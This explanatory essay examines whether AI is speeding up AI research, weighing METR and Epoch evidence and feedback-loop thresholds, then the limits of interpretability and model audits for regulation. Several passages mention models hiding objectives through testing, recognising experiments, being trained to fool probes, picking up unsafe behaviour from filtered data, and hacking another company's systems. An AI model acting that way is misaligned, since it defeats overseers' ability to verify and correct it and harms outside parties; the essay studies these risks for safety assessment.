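If AI were greatly speeding up research, we would expect models to improve faster. But Epoch's capability index rose by only about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with an average of 14 since late 2024. The difference is too small to show a further acceleration. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress in a September 2026 system card.

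Two months later, METR's independent assessment of Anthropic gave a higher figure. METR had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular reports that METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3.

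A range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest acceleration and a clear doubling, so the assessment doesn't contradict the September card. The assessment can also be consistent with Epoch's steady trend. Epoch's frontier follows the best model from any company, so a company that used to improve more slowly than its rivals can double its pace and mainly catch up with them. In addition, some of the models METR saw were unreleased. Anthropic may also pay more attention to the benchmarks in its own index than to those in Epoch's.

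METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thinks growth in compute doesn't explain it. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is far below the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls, but both figures can be right under Amdahl's law. If work that originally took 45% of the time became 12 times as fast with AI, the overall speed-up would be 1.7-fold.

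METR says the 1.9 could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to say by how much.

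### When would progress sustain itself?

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or compute. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to algorithms > 1

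The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. It is low if good ideas quickly become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Estimating how AI capability responds to better algorithms requires a scale on which a percentage change in capability makes sense. Capability is therefore defined as e raised to the power of the Epoch index, so a 1% rise in capability is 0.01 index points. In data on past models, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, or 0.065 points.

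Nobody has a good estimate of the response of research to AI, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each index point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They then compare this with what staff report. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold uplift is right and all of it came over those 16 points, each point added

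ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%, which is below the threshold.

Suppose researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient. This adds about 0.65 index points, which increases research effort by 5.6%. That extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 5.6% more efficient. The next round adds 3.2%, and later rounds keep shrinking. Together, the rounds turn the original 10% gain into about 23%. If each index point increased research effort by 15%, each round would be as large as the one before.

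A loop below the self-sustaining threshold can therefore still more than double the effect of an improvement, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

Adding up the contributions of the causal model's inputs gives another comparison with the trend. If capability rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of either input, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms adds about 7 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds 9 to 10. The sum is 16 to 18 points, close to the 14 to 16 that Epoch's index shows. This agreement supports the model less than it seems to, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever growth in capability compute doesn't explain, so the sum has to come out roughly right.

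### Which inputs could change the answer?

Small changes to the inputs move the estimate to either side of the threshold. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per index point | Estimated per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| True uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Uplift applies only to labour, a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% |
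| All the uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI responds half as strongly to algorithms | 31% | 9% |

A twofold uplift is the top of the 1.4-to-2 range in METR's own survey of technical workers, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves think fourfold is very likely too high. The second change matters even if the staff are right, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and making them four times as productive doesn't give them four times as many chips. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds to labour in proportion to that share, a fourfold gain in labour raises it by only 1.6 times.

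The main weakness on the other side is that 9% is an average over more than a year, whereas the condition depends on how much the next index point will add. AI tools gave little clear benefit at the start of the period and a large one at the end, so the latest points probably added more than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the loop was already over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the response is probably increasing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Also, staff reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model, Opus 4.8.

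The rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra misjudged, is decisive here too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. But tenfold progress fits the aggregate evidence poorly. It would add 15 points a year to Epoch's index by itself, and about 25 with the growth in compute. That is far more than the index shows, unless training compute has grown much more slowly since 2024. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

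The figure of 6.5 in the last row comes from how capabilities respond to training compute, and it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs. If so, a company that stopped adding compute would get less from each new idea than the past trend implies.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how much research responds to AI without asking staff. Data on the trade-off between larger models and more running time imply that one extra index point is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. How much that helps depends on how important AI workers are to research, and their share of research spending should roughly reflect that importance. If running AI models makes up 20% of the spending, each index point adds only 3% to 6% to research.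 To reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half. The trade-off data are from 2023, and no company publishes its share of spending, though a company could resolve that second uncertainty by disclosing the figure.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage free would halve the total cost, and further progress would then depend on the other stage, as in Amdahl's law. AI may also become very good at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, without becoming much better at most other work. A benchmark index made up largely of checkable tasks could then accelerate while the effect on the economy did not. Higher revenue would help sustain the loop, because it pays for more compute. The basic calculation leaves out this effect, partly because it is slower.

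### Fast and slow readings

Ramez Naam thinks the aggregate evidence shows no intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he pointed out that Epoch's index was on its earlier trend and that OpenAI's agents had made little progress on real research tasks. His point about the index still holds for the industry as a whole, but his point about research tasks looks weaker now, since OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October.

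Anthropic starts from the components of AI progress. It argues that most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from sudden insights. Claude now does this kind of work well, so even if it never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. However, agents may use up the easy improvements quickly. Anthropic's figures measure how much its agents do, but not whether later small improvements are worth as much as earlier ones.

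Forecasts differ as widely as these readings. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These answers are compatible, because a model could train its successor without human help and still make progress no faster if it had to wait for the same chips and experiments. The 2025 forecasts are also older than nearly all the evidence in this dispute.

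Delays could make both readings partly right. Faster research today affects models released several months later, after training and testing. It then takes several releases to distinguish a new trend from an unusually good model. If the index sped up from 14 points a year to 28, it would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. Companies may also slow down for other reasons, which would hold back the aggregate trend even if AI was making research faster. For example, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems.

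Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what a delay does to a loop that sustains itself. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase that passes review and testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1. But gains can't grow faster than ln R / τ per year, however much research a company does, where τ is the number of years before an improvement feeds back into research. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small gain would take at least 1.9 years to double. The loop could therefore be self-sustaining for a long time before anyone noticed it in a benchmark trend.

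In Burtsev's model, fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, because more compute and more researchers can raise the pace without changing R. R can also be above 1 for a group of companies when it is below 1 for each company alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Together they have an R of 1.1, although neither could sustain the acceleration alone. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't rule this out.

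Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with only their researchers doubled, only their compute doubled, and both doubled. If managers say that extra researchers would add little without more compute, then AI that works like extra researchers won't add much either, and the slow reading becomes more likely. If they say that doubling researchers alone would help nearly as much as doubling both, compute shortages are a weaker reason to expect the acceleration to fade.

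## Why is this harder for AI models than for physical systems?

People who model the pace of AI progress lack data that companies could disclose, while people who study a single network can have all of its weights and still not know how it works. Some procedures that settle disagreements in physical science, such as budget closure, don't work on networks.

### Nothing has to add up

Methane budgets work because every tonne that enters the air either stays there or gets removed. If estimated emissions exceed the measured increase in the atmosphere plus estimated removals, at least one figure is wrong. No similar quantity connects the parts of a neural network to what it can do.

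The measured contributions of a network's parts may not add up to its total performance, even when every measurement is correct. Suppose a network always answers a question correctly, and either of two parts can produce the answer. Removing one part doesn't change the score, because the other still works, so a researcher who removes one part at a time will measure a contribution of 0% for each. If the network needed both parts, removing either one would reduce its score from 100% to zero, and the two contributions would add up to 200%.

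Researchers can define the parts' contributions so that they always add up to the total, for example by removing the parts in every possible order and averaging each part's effect. Because the sum matches the total by definition, the match is not evidence that anyone has understood the parts.

An incomplete explanation of an AI model can go unnoticed. If a team works out how a model refuses dangerous requests but misses a second mechanism that sometimes switches the refusals off, its explanation may still predict the result of every test the team runs.

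### Replacing a network with its explanation

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a budget by turning the explanation into a working model and checking how much of the original model's behaviour it reproduces. Much of the computation in a language model happens in multilayer perceptrons, usually one per layer. A transcoder is a second network that imitates a perceptron's output using only a few features at a time, and researchers can then try to label those features. A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of all its perceptrons.

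Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features for each token (a word or piece of a word) and measured the error in each layer as

unexplained share = average squared error / variance of the original output

The average over all layers was 27%. A simpler version with ten features in every layer left less than 4% unexplained in the last layer but more than 40% in some middle layers.

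Zhuo and colleagues also traced how features influence one another to produce a particular output. Their diagrams include "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders miss, which make the sums exact but have no interpretation. About 90% of the influence at each step came from features or the input rather than error nodes, but only 62% of the influence reached the output from the input without passing through an error node. The two figures are consistent if a typical path has about five steps, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

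This is the closest thing to a methane budget for a network, because the error nodes show how much of the calculation is missing. The missing part could be noise that hardly affects the output, or it could include the mechanism that matters most for safety, and the error nodes don't show which.

Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour an explanation loses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) simplified the original perceptrons by keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small trained correction. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original with these simplified perceptrons than with transcoders, even though the simplified perceptrons reproduced the original perceptrons' outputs much less accurately.

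A more direct measure is how often the replacement and the original produce the same next token. Barez and colleagues report that a full replacement model does so on only about half of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but only on a narrow set of prompts. At that rate, if the disagreements are independent, the two models would produce the same 100-token answer only 27% of the time, although many of the differences would be harmless. Even a replacement that agreed on 99.99% of tokens could lack a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

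### Many explanations for one network

Even if a replacement matched the original perfectly, others might match it too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle narrow it to one value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations.

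One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can perform its whole task when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to label what each neuron in a circuit computes, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

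Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 0 when its inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "A and B".

They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

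As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Preferring simpler explanations also left more than one.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. XOR has only four possible inputs, so these explanations all agree about what the network will output. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But nobody can test a language model on every input, and two explanations that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree about the untested ones, which are the inputs safety assessments mainly need explanations for.

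### Are the explanations really different?

Later work suggests that some of the variety is superficial. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of tokens. Circuits found with common tokens contained different connections from those found with rare ones, but connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

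The same tests did detect a difference between small networks trained to follow two different rules, so they weren't simply too weak to find one. Two circuits that look different may therefore be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. This mainly addresses the worry about where a computation happens. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't list rival algorithms, so their result doesn't show that only one algorithm fits.

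*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found alternatives that are harder to dismiss. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France in this example). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. The sample is small, and Yavuz inferred the changes from the models' scores for the two answers, without having the models write an answer.

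The features in transcoders aren't unique either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer, varying only the random starting point. With about 32,000 features, 30% had a close match in the other transcoder, and with a million features, only 2% did. In most of these pairs, more than half of the recurring features were near-copies of single neurons in the original network. This is partly good news, because those neurons stay the same each time someone repeats the analysis.

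More experiments can sometimes rule out an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses a network with two routes, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour. A circuit containing only route A reproduces the behaviour, but if that circuit were the whole explanation, disabling A would stop the behaviour. Disabling A in the real network doesn't stop it, because route B still works, so this experiment rules out the one-route explanation.

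Such experiments still rest on assumptions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that a match between a network and an algorithm is not evidence of anything if analysts may use any function, however complicated, to produce it. They have to restrict themselves to simple functions, but the network may not store its information that simply. *Position* (2026) proposes that researchers state their assumptions, including the assumption that a circuit contains every route that matters.

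### A microprocessor that everyone understood

More data may not solve the problem, since Jonas and Kording (2017) ran into trouble even with complete data in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand at every level and that was used in the Apple I and other early computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and every wire. Jonas and Kording used this simulation to start up three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) and analysed the results with standard methods from neuroscience.

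First they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher might conclude from these results that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

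They then looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few did so strongly, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also inferred which regions of the chip influence others by checking whether past activity in one helped predict activity in another. This method correctly identified that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

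Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip computes anything. Many of the results looked like published findings about brains, so a researcher without the chip's design might have taken them for progress.

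The study is less discouraging for AI than it may seem. The games used many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. Interpretability researchers can choose inputs that bring a model closer to repeating a single calculation, and they can do more than switch parts off.

Switching parts off can give misleading results in language models too. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and new cities. But the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was, and replacing those values with the ones from a question about a different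 city changed almost nothing. The model depended on the neurons being on, but there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems that are already understood before trusting those methods on other systems. Blind audits of models with planted problems partly do this. However, the people who plant a problem know only what they trained the model to do. They don't know what each part of the model does, the way a chip's engineers know what every transistor does.

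### Models that change and weights that outsiders can't see

Physicists can study muons for decades because muons don't change, but AI developers replace their models often. In 2026 alone, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, with three other Opus models in between. By the time researchers have explained one model, its developer may have replaced it several times, and the researchers will have to check how much of the explanation still applies. Unlike muons, AI models may also recognise that they are in an experiment, which could affect the results.

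Further training can also change a model in ways that its training data don't reveal. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one copy of a model was trained to behave unsafely in chemistry laboratories. That copy answered safety questions, a filter kept only its safe answers, and a second copy of the original model was trained on them. The second copy gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of a separate set of laboratory questions, up from 20.3% before the training. A copy trained on safe answers from an ordinary model gave unsafe answers to 18.3%. The figures for the trained copies are each averages of only three training runs, but the difference is large. An auditor who had approved the original model and read all the new data might have seen no reason to test the model again after training.

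Part of the mechanism may lie outside the network. Better tools made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting software flaws without any change to its weights, so someone who examined only the weights could not have explained the difference.

Most outsiders can't examine the weights of the leading models. Seth and Sankarapu find that the access given to pre-release evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, is overwhelmingly behavioural. Independent researchers therefore mostly study smaller, open models. The largest in Shabalin and Piotrowski's main analysis had 27 billion weights, and Yavuz's had fewer than two billion. Most leading open models also activate only part of the network for each token, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results for models of that kind.

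### What researchers can do with a network but not with a patient

On the other hand, anyone who does have the weights can run experiments that no doctor or climate scientist could. They can record every activation, and run the same input with and without a change to the network. A single pair of runs shows what the change did on that input. The heart-drug trial had to compare two groups of patients because nobody could give the same person both the drug and the placebo and compare the outcomes.

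The repetition isn't always exact. Yavuz ran some models with low-precision arithmetic to save memory, and changing the batch size slightly changed the scores for the same inputs. But Yavuz could measure this noise and ignore interactions too small to distinguish from it, which is much easier than allowing for all the differences between patients.

Researchers can also test combinations of changes. Testing every subset of 12 neurons took 4,096 experiments per question, whereas a trial of every combination of 12 drugs would need 4,096 groups of patients. Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, since 30 neurons have about a billion subsets. For some models, researchers can also study copies saved during training to see when a mechanism formed.

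Full access to a network makes it easy to test an idea about it, but researchers still have to think of the right idea. For example, the Alignment Research Center can read every weight in its tiny AlgZoo networks but hasn't fully explained the larger ones.

AI systems have started to do some of this work. Wang and colleagues built Mechanist, a group of AI agents that propose a mechanism, test it with a library of 32 methods, check the results and revise the proposal. Mechanist also ran the chemistry experiment. When the researchers had it reproduce 16 published papers, it carried out the experiments more reliably than Claude Code, a general coding agent.

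In one case study, Mechanist investigated how a small model separates facts from people's beliefs. If James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes, but "New Jersey" when asked where the final is. Disabling one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, but on questions about facts only from 78% to 71%. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on questions about facts from 78% to 21%, but raised accuracy on questions about beliefs to 100%.

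These opposite effects are better evidence than a single failure, because general damage to the model would probably have made both kinds of answer worse. But the agents disabled the heads by setting them to zero, the method that was misleading in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. The test is worth repeating with values from other questions instead of zeros.

Automation could make explanations much easier to produce. But if thousands of explanations fit the same network, researchers mainly need experiments that rule some of them out. One of Mechanist's agents checks whether a conclusion holds with other methods, data or models. But all the specialised agents in the case studies ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have missed the same errors, although GPT-5.4 provided a separate review.

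### Can either kind of evidence support what the law asks for?

Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, argue that governments now ask for assurances that behavioural tests can't provide. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access that its safety claims seem to require with the access that independent evaluators can get. They call the difference the audit gap. California's SB-53, for example, kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped its requirement for a third-party safety assessment. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest to closing the gap, because many of its requirements break down into properties that ordinary tests can measure.

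The argument is sound if "verify" means establishing that a model has no hidden objective, since a model could hide one throughout testing. But tests can provide some evidence. Suppose a thorough set of tests would expose half of all models with a hidden objective and never flag a model without one. Passing would then halve the odds that a model has a hidden objective. That is useful, but odds of 1 to 19 would only fall to 1 to 38.

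Regulators already accept aircraft and medical devices based on tests and a reasoned safety case. Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI is different because engineers know fairly well how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they have to work in. AI models don't yet have comparable limits. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for AI, but the lack of limits also weakens internal evidence, because a mechanism that researchers have studied under some conditions may work differently under others.

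The survey of laws is less convincing than the argument about tests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that deciding how much access evaluators should be able to get is partly a value judgement.

They accept that interpretability can't close the gap yet, and propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would support a specific claim using three methods: a probe, an experiment that changes the parts of the network thought to be responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would then repeat all three in a computing environment that keeps the weights secret. They take most seriously the objection that this would replace overconfidence in behavioural tests with overconfidence in internal ones. They answer that agreement between three methods is more convincing than any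 one result.

That depends on how independent the methods are. If all three rely on the same examples of the behaviour, they could all miss a form of it that the examples don't include, just as a common-cause failure can disable a whole set of pumps. A developer could also train a model to do well on the probe without changing how it behaves in practice, a risk that Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge.

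A bigger problem is that the pilot covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of test cases, such as that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be checked this way, so the pilot wouldn't verify the claims that Seth and Sankarapu are most worried about. It could still show whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of tests isn't yet practical for models with more than 405 billion.

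If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to support. Governments could do some of this now by requiring evidence that a model refused certain requests under stated conditions and against a stated level of effort, and by no longer treating that evidence as proof of what the model would do under all other conditions.
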